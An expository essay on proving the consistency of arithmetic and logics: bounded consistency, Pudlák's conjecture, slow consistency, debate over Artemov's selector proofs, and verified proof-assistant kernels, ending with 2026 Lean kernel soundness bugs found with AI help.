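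For the lower bound, Friedman and Pudlák adapted the Gödel sentence. Let D be a sentence stating that D itself has no proof in T with at most n symbols. If D had such a proof, D would be false and T could refute it by calculation, so T would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, D is true and any proof of it has more than n symbols. But T can derive D from Con(T, n) in relatively few steps, so a very short proof of Con(T, n) would give a proof of D with at most n symbols, which is impossible.

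### The price of a million symbols

Suppose a user wants a certificate that no proof of up to a million bits leads to a contradiction. A brute-force search would check about 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ strings. Under the sharper bounds, if we set the unknown constants to 1, the certificate needs only between about 2,500 and a million bits (125 kilobytes).

The bound for PA is less precise, because Pudlák's theorem guarantees a polynomial bound but not a linear one. The certificate would take a trillion bits, or 125 gigabytes, if its length grew as n², and 125 petabytes if it grew as n³.

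Larger guarantees soon become impractical, whatever the polynomial. Willard's engineer might be satisfied to know that no proof of a contradiction fits in the universe. If that limit is 10⁸⁰ bits, then by the sharper lower bound, again with the constant set to 1, the certificate would need at least about 10⁷⁵ bits, too many for anyone to write down.

A user willing to trust PA + Con(PA) can get the certificate with almost no work. Con(PA) covers proofs of every length, so the user only has to substitute the number 1,000,000, which takes 20 binary digits. The long certificate in PA avoids this extra assumption, but it still relies on PA.

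### Certifying a stronger theory

For Pudlák, the important consequence of Gödel's theorem is that no one theory can prove the consistency of all the others. He conjectures that a version of this holds for proofs of limited length, namely that if T proves Con(S), then no polynomial in n bounds the lengths of the proofs of Con(T, n) in S. For example, PA would have no polynomial-length proofs that PA + Con(PA) derives no contradiction in n symbols or fewer.

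The 2018 paper *The Consistency of Arithmetic* describes what this would mean for a sceptic called Ulphia, who trusts only a system much weaker than PA and finds only the bounded statements meaningful. If the conjectured lower bounds hold, any certificate she accepts will rule out only contradictions with proofs much shorter than the certificate. She might reasonably conclude that searching for a contradiction in PA is still worthwhile.

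A proof of the conjecture would also settle the famous problem of whether P = NP, that is, whether every question with quickly checkable answers can also be solved quickly. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and coNP is the class for which every "no" has one. Whether T has a contradiction with at most n symbols is an NP question, and Con(T, n) states that the answer is "no". Pudlák showed that if NP and coNP were the same, some theory would have polynomial-length proofs of Con(T, n) for every consistent T, which the conjecture rules out. The conjecture therefore implies that NP ≠ coNP, which in turn implies that P ≠ NP.

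Pudlák's conjecture is still open. Monroe (2026), in *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories*, says that a weaker claim is also open, namely that every sound theory S has some true extension whose bounded consistency S cannot prove in polynomial length. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved several long-sought lower bounds in complexity theory. That November, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he felt a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". Such a proof would remove one obstacle to proving Pudlák's conjecture but would not establish it, because the conjecture is stronger than P ≠ NP.

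S can sometimes prove the bounded consistency of a theory T in polynomial length even when T is stronger than S. Pavel Hrubeš used a Rosser-style sentence to construct true extensions of S with this property. A more natural example comes from a weakened form of Con(PA).

### Slow consistency

Let IΣx be PA with induction restricted to Σx formulas. Every proof in PA is a proof in some IΣx, so Con(PA) amounts to "for every x, IΣx is consistent". Sy-David Friedman, Michael Rathjen and Andreas Weiermann weakened this to "for every x, if F(x) has a value, then IΣx is consistent", which they called slow consistency.

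The function F grows extraordinarily fast. It belongs to a hierarchy that starts with F₀(n) = n + 1, and each next function applies the previous one n + 1 times. So F₁(2) = 5, F₂(2) = 23, and F₃(2) has more than 120 million digits. The hierarchy continues through infinitely many levels, and F is the function at level ε₀, the ordinal Gentzen used in his consistency proof.

F(x) has a value for every x, so the added condition excludes nothing, and slow consistency is true exactly when Con(PA) is. But PA cannot prove that F is total. For each particular n, it can prove that F(n) has a value, just as it can prove by Mostowski's method that each particular IΣn is consistent.

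The weaker statement is still unprovable in PA. Freund and Pakhomov (2017) explain in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* that this statement is equivalent to the ordinary consistency statement for PA with its axioms listed on a delayed schedule, where induction for Σn formulas appears only at step F(n). A computer can follow this schedule but not Feferman's redescription of the axioms, so Gödel's theorem applies here.

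Slow consistency is also strictly weaker than Con(PA), because adding it to PA does not make Con(PA) provable. In *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic*, Henk and Pakhomov (2016) study three variants that all lie strictly between PA and PA + Con(PA). The gap between slow consistency and Con(PA) is large, since Con(PA) is equivalent to ε₀ repetitions of slow consistency, where each stage adds the slow consistency of the stages before it. Freund and Pakhomov give a new proof of this equivalence.

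Freund and Pakhomov also show that PA has polynomial-length proofs of the bounded consistency of PA plus slow consistency, even though PA cannot prove slow consistency itself. A weak part of PA proves that if F(n) has a value, then this larger theory has no proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols, and PA has polynomial-length proofs that F(n) has a value. The result does not refute Pudlák's conjecture, because the larger theory does not prove Con(PA), and Freund and Pakhomov show that their method fails for PA + Con(PA).

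## Whether a proof for every instance is a proof of consistency

PA proves the consistency of each of its finite parts, and it also proves that it has all these proofs. Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, argues that this amounts to a proof in PA that PA is consistent. He first made the case in *The Provability of Consistency* (2019), and Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, gives the latest version. He accepts Gödel's second theorem but thinks that logicians have misread it for ninety years. His argument has four steps:

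1. The statement that PA is consistent is really a series of claims, one for each number n: "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA". Call this claim C(n).
2. To prove a series in PA, it is enough to have a computable procedure that turns any n into a PA proof of the nth claim, together with one PA proof that the procedure always works. Artemov calls the procedure a selector and the pair a selector proof.
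3. PA has a selector proof of the series C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on.
4. So PA proves its own consistency.

The mathematics in step 3 is correct, and the dispute is about the first two steps. The survey *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* credits Artemov with vindicating Hilbert's programme "to some extent". In *Forward*, a post to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, Chow (2019) found no new philosophical insight, because logicians had long known that strong theories can prove each of their finite parts consistent.

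### Why a series?

Mathematicians use selector proofs without calling them that. One example is the proof of complete induction, the principle that if a property holds of a number whenever it holds of all smaller numbers, then it holds of every number. PA cannot express this for all properties in one sentence, because its sentences quantify only over numbers, so it has a separate theorem for each formula. The textbook proof shows how to prove each theorem by applying ordinary induction to "every number below x has the property". This method is a selector, and PA can prove that it works for every formula. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, concludes that anyone who rejects selector proofs must also deny that PA proves complete induction.

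The example of complete induction shows less than Artemov needs. PA's language can express complete induction only as a series, but it can express consistency as the single sentence Con(PA), so he has to explain why we should not use that sentence.

His explanation is that Con(PA) claims too much. PA proves a sentence only if it is true in all of PA's models, including the non-standard ones. Con(PA) is false in some of the non-standard ones, but only because of a non-standard element that does not correspond to any proof someone could write down. In *Forward*, Artemov (2019) compares this to testing the claim "no real number is a root of x² + 1" in the complex numbers. The root i is a "fake witness" because it isn't real.

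The proof theorist Anton Freund did not accept the comparison. In a message that Artemov (2019) quotes in another mailing-list thread, *Provability of Consistency*, Freund points out that the real numbers and the complex numbers are both definite sets, but there is no set of non-standard numbers, because an element is non-standard only relative to a particular model. Con(PA) is about the natural numbers, like any other sentence of arithmetic.

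Freund's answer seems right. PA's theorem that x + y = y + x also holds for the additional elements of every non-standard model, but nobody concludes that the theorem is about them or that it is too strong.

Artemov (2025), in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, also argues from logical strength. Adding Con(PA) to PA produces a stronger theory, while adding every C(n) does not, because PA already proves each one. But the same is true of every true Π1 sentence that PA cannot prove, since PA proves each instance of such a sentence by calculation. The difference in strength therefore does not show that "PA is consistent" means the series of C(n).

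### Two selectors

Artemov's selector makes Mostowski's theorem about finite parts into a procedure. Given a derivation in PA, it does the following:

1. Find a number k such that the derivation uses only the first k axioms of PA.
2. Write out PA's proof that these k axioms are consistent.
3. Infer that this particular derivation does not end in 0 = 1.

Each step is mechanical, and PA can prove that the result is always a correct proof.

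The same idea gives an even shorter selector proof for a stronger theory. Let PA^ω be the theory obtained from PA by adding Con(PA), then the consistency statement of the resulting theory, and so on through all the finite stages. Any derivation in PA^ω uses only finitely many axioms, so it belongs to some stage, and the next stage has an axiom stating that this one is consistent. The selector only has to find that axiom. If PA^ω is consistent, then by Gödel's theorem it still does not prove Con(PA^ω).

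There is also a selector for PA that does not use Mostowski's theorem. Given n, it first checks whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA:

- If not, it writes out the check as a PA proof of C(n).
- If so, it takes the proof of 0 = 1 and adds a few lines that derive C(n) from it, since everything follows from a contradiction.

Grobner shows that this two-case construction works for any theory that extends elementary arithmetic (EA) and has axioms a computer can recognize. Each such theory can prove that the selector never fails.

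The two-case selector is useless for a derivation that someone has written down, because anyone can check whether its last line is 0 = 1. Artemov's selector also proves, as an intermediate step, that a finite set of axioms is consistent, which shows that none of the infinitely many other derivations from those axioms ends in 0 = 1. But this useful step is Mostowski's theorem, which does not depend on Artemov's view of what consistency means.

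### What Gödel's theorem excludes

The proof theorist Lev Beklemishev asked Artemov in 2019 exactly which consistency proofs Gödel's theorem rules out. Artemov answered in December 2025 by distinguishing compact from non-compact proofs. A selector proof is compact if PA proves that all the selector's outputs are proofs in one finite part of PA.

For any finite part W of PA and any property that PA's language can express, PA proves that any number W proves to have the property does have it. So if PA proves that W proves every C(n), PA also proves that every C(n) is true, which is Con(PA). The same argument, which Artemov credits to Gadsby, shows that for other properties F, the series F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on has a compact selector proof exactly when PA proves "every x has F".

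Gödel's theorem therefore rules out compact selector proofs of PA's consistency but allows non-compact ones. Artemov's proof is non-compact because derivations with more complex formulas require more induction, and no finite part of PA has enough induction for all of them.

This precisely answers Beklemishev's question, but it does not show that a non-compact selector proof is a proof of consistency. The two-case selector is also non-compact, for a much less interesting reason. If PA is consistent, the second case never occurs, so every output is a simple calculation that can be done in Robinson arithmetic (Q). But PA cannot prove that the second case never occurs, since that would amount to proving Con(PA). It therefore cannot prove that Q is always enough.

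### From provable to true

PA proves that for every n, the selector's output is a PA proof of C(n). To derive Con(PA) from this, PA would have to infer that C(n) is true for every n, which requires a reflection principle that PA lacks. For any particular number, such as 7, computing the selector's output gives a PA proof of C(7). PA therefore proves C(0), C(1) and every later claim separately, but not the single statement that C(n) holds for every n.

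Artemov thinks there is nothing left to infer, because every actual derivation has a number and the series covers them all. But he needs the missing inference to apply his result. Suppose PA proves "every x has F", where F is a property that a computer can check, and a user wants to know why F holds of 7. If F did not hold of 7, PA would be inconsistent, and some number k would code a derivation of 0 = 1. Artemov claims that the selector proof rules this out, making PA a "self-certified verification engine" that needs no outside assumption.

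The selector produces a PA proof of C(k), the claim that k does not code a proof of 0 = 1. But if k did code such a proof, PA would be inconsistent and would prove every sentence, including C(k). A PA proof of C(k) is therefore no reason to think that C(k) is true, unless the user already trusts PA.

Freund (2019) raised a similar objection on the mailing list, in *Provability of Consistency*. In his view, the truth of PA's Π1 theorems was what mattered for Hilbert's programme. This follows from Con(PA), but one cannot derive it in the same way from Artemov's series. Artemov (2019) replied in the same thread that Freund's mathematics was correct but irrelevant, because Hilbert asked in the 1920s about actual derivations, before anyone had coded proofs as numbers.

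Artemov may be right about the history, but Freund's question matters more to someone who uses a theorem prover, because consistency is valuable mainly as a guarantee that certain theorems are true.

Freund also objected that Hilbert wanted to justify PA in a weaker theory. The weaker theory EA can prove that Artemov's selector works, but the selector's outputs are proofs in PA, and they use more and more of PA's induction axioms. Someone who trusts EA and doubts PA would accept that these proofs exist without accepting their conclusions.

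### What a selector proof is equivalent to

The strongest evidence against Artemov's interpretation is a theorem that Aleksandar Ignjatović noted in 1994 and Gadsby develops. For theories T and W with enough arithmetic, T has a selector proof that W is consistent exactly when T proves Con(T) → Con(W), that is, "if T is consistent, then so is W".

To see why, suppose first that T has such a selector proof. The following argument can then be carried out in T. If some number coded a proof of 0 = 1 in W, T could prove this by calculation. But T also proves that the number does not code one, so T would be inconsistent. Hence, if T is consistent, so is W.

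If T proves Con(T) → Con(W), a variant of the two-case selector works. Given n, the selector checks whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1 in W. If n does not, the selector writes out the calculation that shows this. If n does, then W is inconsistent, so T must be too. The selector then searches for a contradiction in T, which it will eventually find, and derives the required claim from it.

When W is T itself, the condition becomes "if T is consistent, then T is consistent". Every theory proves this, so the mere existence of a selector proof in T of T's consistency provides no information about T.

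The theorem also holds for other properties F that a computer can check. PA has a selector proof of the series F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on exactly when PA + Con(PA) proves "every x has F". Artemov stresses that selector proofs add no new theorems to PA. This is true if a selector proof establishes only the separate instances. If it also establishes the general statement, then accepting selector proofs means accepting Con(PA), which is what PA was supposed to prove.

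Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently found in 2019 that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA). This follows from the same theorem. If PA had such a proof, it would prove that the consistency of PA implies the consistency of PA + Con(PA). PA + Con(PA) would then prove its own consistency, contrary to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The limit matters because a reasoner who treats PA's selector proofs as proofs of general statements ends up with PA + Con(PA). The philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck (2019), in *Provability of Consistency*, raised a similar worry, arguing that if Hilbert were to use a system of such "schematic" proofs, he would have to prove that system consistent, and not just PA.

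Adding a second layer to selector proofs does not extend them to any new series. In a two-layer proof, a selector produces, for each n, a proof that some other procedure produces a proof of the nth claim. Gadsby shows that any series with such a proof already has an ordinary selector proof.

Selector proofs are more informative when W is stronger than T, because T then has to prove a nontrivial conditional. For example, PA has a selector proof that PA plus slow consistency is consistent, and Freund and Pakhomov used an explicit selector to establish a result of this kind. PA also has selector proofs of several statements about numbers that it cannot prove in general form. These include the strengthened finite Ramsey theorem and the statement that F(x) has a value for every x, where F is the extremely fast-growing function in the definition of slow consistency. But PA has no selector proof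 that F(F(x)) always has a value. Whether or not selector proofs count as proofs of consistency, these results show how far what PA can prove instance by instance extends beyond its general theorems.

### Certificates for bad theories

The two-case selector works equally well for an inconsistent theory. *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (Heck 2019) points out that IΣ1, a fragment of PA, proves the following about every theory T containing Q: for every n, T proves that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T. This is true even when T is PA with 0 = 1 as an extra axiom. Heck credited Visser with most of the technical facts and compared this kind of consistency to Rosser's, which some inconsistent theories also have.

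Artemov (2019) answered the next day that the analysis was correct but concerned a notion he had discussed only to reject. Heck (2019) replied that Artemov's informal proof, when written out formally, proves exactly the statement in question.

Part of the disagreement is that Heck's statement requires only that a proof exist for each n, while Artemov wants an explicit procedure that produces the proof. But this makes little difference to what PA can establish. Gadsby observes that if PA proves that every claim in a series has a proof, then searching for the first proof of each claim is a selector. Artemov requires a selector to be primitive recursive, which means roughly that its running time has a bound calculable in advance. A search may not meet this condition, but the two-case selector does.

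The theory U, which is PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, is a harder test because it is consistent if PA is. U proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in U. Using the two-case selector, it also proves that for every n, there is a proof in U that n does not code such a proof. U therefore proves that the selector produces a proof of a false statement for at least one number.

If PA is consistent, every proof that the selector produces in U has a true conclusion. Artemov could say that the series is right about U and the ordinary theorem ¬Con(U) is wrong. But a machine that reasoned in U would have no grounds for preferring the series. It would conclude that it was inconsistent and that its certificates were unreliable.

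Artemov's main defence is that a selector proof of consistency must be "contentual", meaning that it must express a real mathematical argument that the derivation contains no contradiction. The two-case selector fails this requirement because, if n coded a proof of 0 = 1, the selector would only produce what Artemov calls a "fake proof" that n did not.

Grobner formalizes the requirement. The selector must extract the finite set of axioms that a derivation uses, prove this set consistent, and conclude that the derivation does not end in 0 = 1. This definition excludes the two-case selector but not inconsistent theories. Grobner proves that every extension of PA with computer-recognizable axioms has a selector proof of this stricter kind, whether or not the extension is consistent.

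For example, let T be PA with 0 = 1 as an extra axiom, and take the derivation whose only line is 0 = 1. The set of axioms it uses contains just 0 = 1. The stricter selector argues in T as follows:

1. The axiom 0 = 1 is true, because T proves it.
2. The rules of proof lead only from truths to truths.
3. 0 = 1 is not true.
4. So no derivation from this axiom ends in 0 = 1, and the one-line derivation does not either.

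Each step is a theorem of T, although the conclusion is absurd. The stricter selector also works for U. If a derivation uses the axiom that PA is inconsistent, U proves that this axiom is true and continues in the same way. The conclusion is correct in this case, but it rests on a false premise.

Artemov's 2024 paper likewise extends his result to every theory that contains PA, with no exception for U or for inconsistent theories. He concedes there that we should trust such a proof only as much as we trust T. In his 2026 paper, he explains that the informal argument establishes consistency, and that it fails if T is inconsistent. Writing the argument out in T only confirms that it uses no assumptions beyond T's axioms.

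He adds that his critics also rely on informal judgement, since no formal test can establish that Con(PA) expresses consistency and that Rosser's sentence does not.

However, judging that an argument is contentual demands more than judging that a formula expresses consistency. A logician can recognize that Con(PA) expresses PA's consistency while doubting that PA is consistent. But the arguments for PA and for PA plus 0 = 1 follow the same pattern, and the second fails only because 0 = 1 is false. To decide whether the argument for a theory is contentual, a user therefore has to decide whether the theory's axioms are true, and someone who already knows that they are true does not need a consistency proof.

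### One sentence or a series

Willard keeps a single consistency statement but weakens the arithmetic and the proof rules, while Artemov keeps all of PA's arithmetic and its ordinary proofs but has to replace the single statement with a series. The approaches are compatible because Willard changes the theory and Artemov changes what counts as proving its consistency. Neither produces a proof that would reassure someone who doubted the theory.

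A proof for every instance and a proof of consistency differ in what a prover can do with them. A prover that has proved a Π1 sentence Φ in IS_D(PA) can also prove there that the negation of Φ has no proof. A prover working in PA can prove of any particular derivation that it does not end in the negation of Φ, but it cannot prove that no derivation does. Artemov expects his result to remove "perceived logical barriers" to self-verifying theorem provers and AI, but even a selector proof that covers every candidate derivation would not let a machine using PA prove that a search for a proof of the negation must fail.

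## Proof assistants that verify their own checkers

Anyone who uses a theorem prover relies on a program as well as a theory, and Gödel's theorem does not prevent the prover from verifying the program. Since 2006, several groups have used proof assistants to verify the code that checks proofs, often in the same system or a close relative of it. A complete result also requires the underlying logic to be consistent. The groups that established consistency had to add an assumption or use a stronger logic, and the others left the question open.

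### Two ways a kernel can fail

Proof assistants are large programs, and users keep adding search procedures and libraries to them. To avoid trusting all this code, designers of proof assistants have a small part of the program, the kernel, check every proof. A bug elsewhere may keep a user from finding a proof, but it cannot make a correct kernel accept an invalid one.

HOL Light, a prover for higher-order logic (HOL), has a kernel of only about 400 lines. Other parts of the program can call the kernel to apply a rule of inference, but only the kernel can create an object of type "theorem". *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), by the prover's author, John Harrison, describes two errors in earlier provers of the same family.

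One was an error in the logic. Early versions let users define a constant using a type variable α, which stands for any type, even if α did not appear in the constant's own type. A user could define c as the statement "the type α has exactly one element". This makes c true when α is replaced by a one-element type and false when it is replaced by the type of truth values. Since c is the same constant in both cases, true equals false, so even a program that implements this logic perfectly can prove a contradiction.

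The other was an error in the code, which did not always rename variables when it should have. For example, a function might receive a truth value called x, ignore it, and return a fixed object of type α that is also called x. HOL treats the two as different variables because their types differ, and it can prove that the function gives the same result for true and false. If the code replaces α with the type of truth values and renames nothing, the two variables become one and the function returns whatever it receives, so the theorem then states that true equals false.

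### HOL Light with and without infinity

Harrison used HOL Light to try to rule out both kinds of error in HOL Light itself. His proof shows exactly where the extra assumption is needed.

HOL starts with two types: bool, which contains true and false, and ind, whose elements are unspecified individuals. For any two types, there is also a type of functions from one to the other. The logic has ten rules of inference and three mathematical axioms. One of these, the axiom of infinity, is that some function from ind to ind gives different outputs for different inputs but misses at least one element of ind. The successor function on the natural numbers behaves this way, since it never gives 0. No function on a finite set does, so ind must be infinite.

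Harrison defined the types, terms and rules of HOL as data inside HOL Light, which means that the proof involves two copies of the logic. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), who built on his work, call the copy under study inner HOL and the copy that does the proving outer HOL. The argument has four steps:

1. Outer HOL assigns a set to each inner type. The type bool gets a set with two elements, ind gets some non-empty set, and a function type gets the set of all functions between the sets for its two parts.
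2. Each inner term gets an element of the set for its type. A formula is a term of type bool, so its value is true or false.
3. Every provable formula has the value true, because each rule leads only from true formulas to true ones. One rule, for example, infers s = u from s = t and t = u. If s and t have the same value, and t and u do too, then so do s and u.
4. The formula False has the value false, so inner HOL does not prove it.

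Only step 1 needs an extra assumption. A function in outer HOL can return values of only one type, so all the sets have to fit inside a single outer type, which Harrison calls I.

Suppose first that inner HOL has no axiom of infinity. Then ind can have just one element. There are 4 functions from bool to bool, 2⁴ = 16 functions from those to bool, and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 functions from those to bool. Each of these sets is finite, so natural numbers can encode all of them. Outer HOL's own axiom of infinity gives it the natural numbers, so it proves, with no added assumption, that HOL without infinity is consistent.

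If inner HOL does have the axiom of infinity, ind needs an infinite set, such as the natural numbers. There are then as many functions from ind to bool as there are real numbers, even more functions from those to bool, and so on. Outer HOL has a type for each of these sets, but it cannot prove that any single type has room for them all. Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026), in *HOL in HOL*, explain that every HOL type comes from ind in finitely many steps, whereas I has to be at least as large as everything that finitely many steps can reach. Harrison therefore added an axiom, which states that there is a type I with two properties:

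- I is larger than the set for ind.
- If a set is smaller than I, so is the set of all its subsets.

Standard set theory proves that there are sets like this, so few mathematicians would object to the axiom. Harrison needs it only to build the sets. When ind is finite and I is the natural numbers, HOL can prove both properties, since any set smaller than the natural numbers is finite and has finitely many subsets. Harrison could use the same proof for both results, except that the infinite case has a last step showing that the axiom of infinity is true.

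Without the added axiom, the theorem becomes the conditional statement that HOL is consistent if some type is large enough. Benzmüller and Kirchner proved a version of this in Isabelle/HOL, a related prover, with seven assumptions in place of Harrison's axiom. If HOL is consistent, it cannot prove that a suitable type exists, because it would then prove its own consistency.

Benzmüller and Kirchner also found a way of adding infinity that needs no extra assumption. They replaced the axiom of infinity with a series of sentences, "there are at least n individuals", one for each n. Isabelle/HOL proves that HOL with all these sentences is consistent. A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of them, and a large enough finite model makes those true. Pakhomov's set theory proves its own consistency by much the same reasoning. The argument fails for the axiom of infinity because no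 finite model satisfies that single sentence.

The result for HOL without infinity is still useful. According to Harrison, almost all the implementation bugs in HOL provers had involved renaming variables, and those bugs produce a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity. The example with two variables called x needs only truth values.

But an unsound HOL Light could also have "proved" itself correct. Harrison gave two replies. First, he thought it unlikely that a bug nobody had noticed anywhere else would turn up in this particular proof. Second, Steven Obua had written software that lets Isabelle check HOL Light's proofs. Isabelle implements a similar logic with very different code, so it probably does not have the same bugs. The second reply is stronger because it does not rely on HOL Light to check itself.

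The proof also left out the rules for making definitions, which had caused the contradiction with the constant c. It described the code only approximately and did not account for a known weakness of OCaml, the language HOL Light is written in. OCaml let programs change the characters in a string at any time, so a program could alter a name inside a term that the kernel had already checked.

### Down to the machine code

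Later work closed these gaps. In *HOL with Definitions* (2014), Kumar, Arthan and colleagues extended Harrison's proof to the rules for definitions. They also produced a kernel in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, and proved that it makes only the inferences that HOL allows. Their 2016 paper, *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, gives a fuller account.

They began their soundness theorem with an explicit assumption, as Benzmüller and Kirchner point out, that some type behaves like the universe of set theory, and they added no axiom. The assumption does the same job as Harrison's axiom, but anyone who reads the theorem can see it.

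In 2022, Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen, Ramana Kumar and Thomas Sewell presented Candle, a complete prover built on this kernel and modelled on HOL Light. They used HOL4, another prover for the same logic, to prove Candle correct down to the machine code that the CakeML compiler produces. Candle's users still have to trust HOL4, the hardware and the assumption about sets, but not a compiler or a programming language's runtime system.

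Jared Davis took a different approach with Milawa, a prover for a simpler logic of recursive functions on numbers, symbols and lists. Its first checker accepts only elementary steps, and each of the ten later checkers accepts larger steps than the one before. Before Milawa switches to a new checker, the current one must verify a proof that anything the new one accepts can also be proved in elementary steps. The last checker, at level 11, resembles a full automatic prover.

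This process shows that the higher levels prove nothing new, but it cannot show that the first level is consistent. Myreen and Davis established the first level's consistency in HOL4 by proving that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel's code follows it, and that the Lisp system running the code works correctly down to the machine code. They needed no extra assumption about large types, because HOL4's logic can already define everything that Milawa's logic describes. Anyone who relies on the result has to trust HOL4's stronger logic instead of Milawa's.

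### Checkers for Rocq and Lean

Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean use dependent type theory, in which a proposition is a type and a proof is an object of that type. To check a proof, the kernel works out the object's type and compares it with the proposition. Comparing them often requires running programs that appear in the types, so the check may never finish if one of those programs doesn't stop.

In the MetaRocq project, Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues formalized Rocq's type theory in Rocq and verified a type checker for it. They assume strong normalization, which means that every computation on a well-typed object stops. This assumption implies that the theory is consistent, because running a proof of False would produce a basic object of type False, and none exists. So if Rocq is consistent, it cannot prove the assumption. Without it, the project's theorems establish neither that Rocq is consistent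 nor that the checker always reaches an answer. The project has still exposed at least one bug in Rocq, involving the removal of unused variables.

The same assumption is false for Lean, as Thierry Coquand and Andreas Abel showed with a construction that leads to well-typed objects whose computation never stops. Mario Carneiro's checker for Lean, written in Lean and described in *Lean4Lean* (2024), therefore stops with an error after 1,000 nested calls of certain kinds. All of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, stays within this limit, and the checker takes only 20 to 50 percent longer than the official kernel, which is written in C++.

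Carneiro wants to prove that if the checker accepts an object, the object has the stated type according to Lean's rules. Such a proof would not imply that the rules are consistent, so Gödel's theorem does not rule it out. In earlier work, he argued on paper that Lean is consistent if set theory remains consistent when certain very large infinite sets, called inaccessible cardinals, are assumed to exist. Lean has since gained some features that this proof does not cover. According to the abstract of the January 2026 POPL talk *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean*, nobody had yet formalized a soundness proof for Lean's theory.

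The checker's verification is also unfinished. Carneiro has proved the main checking functions correct, but not the code that handles inductive types or adds new definitions. (A user defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its elements, as 0 and the successor operation build the natural numbers.) Some of his proofs depend on conjectures, such as the claim that any two types of the same object are equal by Lean's rules. He once thought he had proved this claim, but the proof contained an error. *Encoding Lean's Type Theory in Dedukti* (2026) reported in September that work on a formal proof was still under way.

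Even the unfinished verification exposed a soundness bug in the official kernel. Lean stores a number with each expression to record whether the expression contains variables bound outside it. The number has a fixed size and could overflow in a deeply nested expression. Lean would then print an error message and continue with the value 0, which means there are no such variables. Carneiro noticed the problem when he could not prove that the function that computes the number was correct. By nesting an operation 2²⁴ times (about 16.8 million), he could make Lean treat two different types as equal, which leads to a contradiction.

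Lean now crashes in this situation instead of carrying on. But the function's definition inside Lean's logic has not changed, so Carneiro's verification still uses an assumption about it that can be disproved in Lean. Anything follows from a false assumption, so strictly speaking the formal theorem guarantees nothing yet. In practice the assumption fails only for expressions too large for Lean to build, and a reader has to check that the proof does not rely on those cases.

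### Verifying a procedure and then running it

A prover can also verify a program in order to use it in proofs. Suppose a user wants to show that a formula containing 20 basic statements, joined by "and", "or" and "not", is true whichever of the statements are true. There are 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, and a proof that handled each one by basic rules of inference would be enormous. The user can do this instead:

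1. Represent formulas of this kind as data, and define what each piece of data means.
2. Write a program that tries every combination and returns "yes" if the formula is always true.
3. Prove that whenever the program returns "yes", the formula is true.
4. Let the kernel run the program on the given formula. If it returns "yes", the theorem from step 3 proves the formula.

This technique is called computational reflection, or proof by reflection. The user proves the theorem in step 3 only once, and can then apply it to any number of formulas. This adds a new proof procedure to the prover without requiring users to trust any new code, because the kernel has checked the theorem and runs the program itself.

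The theorem in step 3 is a reflection principle, which states that if the program accepts A, then A is true. The prover can establish it because the program handles only a limited class of formulas, and the prover can define truth for that class. It could not prove this principle for a program that accepts whatever the prover's own theory proves. The principle would then be "if this theory proves A, then A", and by Löb's theorem the theory can prove that only when it already proves A.

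Milawa avoids this by proving only that whatever a new checker accepts has an elementary proof. It does not prove in its own logic that everything with an elementary proof is true. A kernel command replaces one checker with the next.

In 1995 Harrison doubted that anyone had convincingly shown reflection to be useful in practice, according to a forum comment. Georges Gonthier has since given a striking example of its usefulness with his Coq proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map. The proof has to deal with 633 configurations, and Gonthier verified a program that checks them.

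Lean's kernel is not very efficient at running such programs, which according to Carneiro is one reason why proofs by reflection are fairly rare in Lean. Users can speed them up with `native_decide`, which compiles the program and accepts the result. Reflection requires no additional trust when the kernel runs the verified program, but with `native_decide` users must also trust the whole compiler. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that known bugs in this larger body of code have produced proofs of False.

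### Kernel bugs in 2026

*The Equational Theories Project* (2025) defines a soundness bug as one that lets somebody obtain a kernel-certified proof of False, and therefore of every other statement. According to Carneiro, nobody ever reported one in the Lean 3 kernel. The Lean 4 kernel has extra features, many of which make it faster, and it has had several soundness bugs. The release notes from July and August (Lean, 2026) describe five, and AI helped find or exploit at least four of them.

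| Release | Fault | Who found or exploited it | Other checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean 4.32.1, 22 July | Stray variables in some definitions | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator not affected |
| Lean 4.32.2, 28 July | Unchecked arguments in nested inductive types | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | Comparator affected; nanoda free of this bug |
| Lean 4.33.1, 21 August | Faulty test for whether a type is a proposition | OpenAI's internal models generated an exploit | Nanoda accepted the false proof |
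| Lean 4.33.1, 21 August | Equality checks that depended on earlier checks | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | Nanoda rejected the false proofs |
| Lean 4.33.1, 21 August | Memory corruption when a counter overflowed | Not named | Nanoda not affected |

Comparator is a tool for checking untrusted proofs. It allows only a conservative set of axioms and forbids `native_decide`. Nanoda is an independent kernel for Lean that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

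The bug in nested inductive types attracted the most attention. On 25 July Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of his report.

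The disproof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda. According to the developers' account, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, it got past both checkers because of two unrelated bugs. The official kernel never checked a certain part of the proof. The old version of nanoda did check that part, but a different bug let it through. Kumar thought the combination was a coincidence, though he could not rule out that the AI model had seen a report of nanoda's bug.

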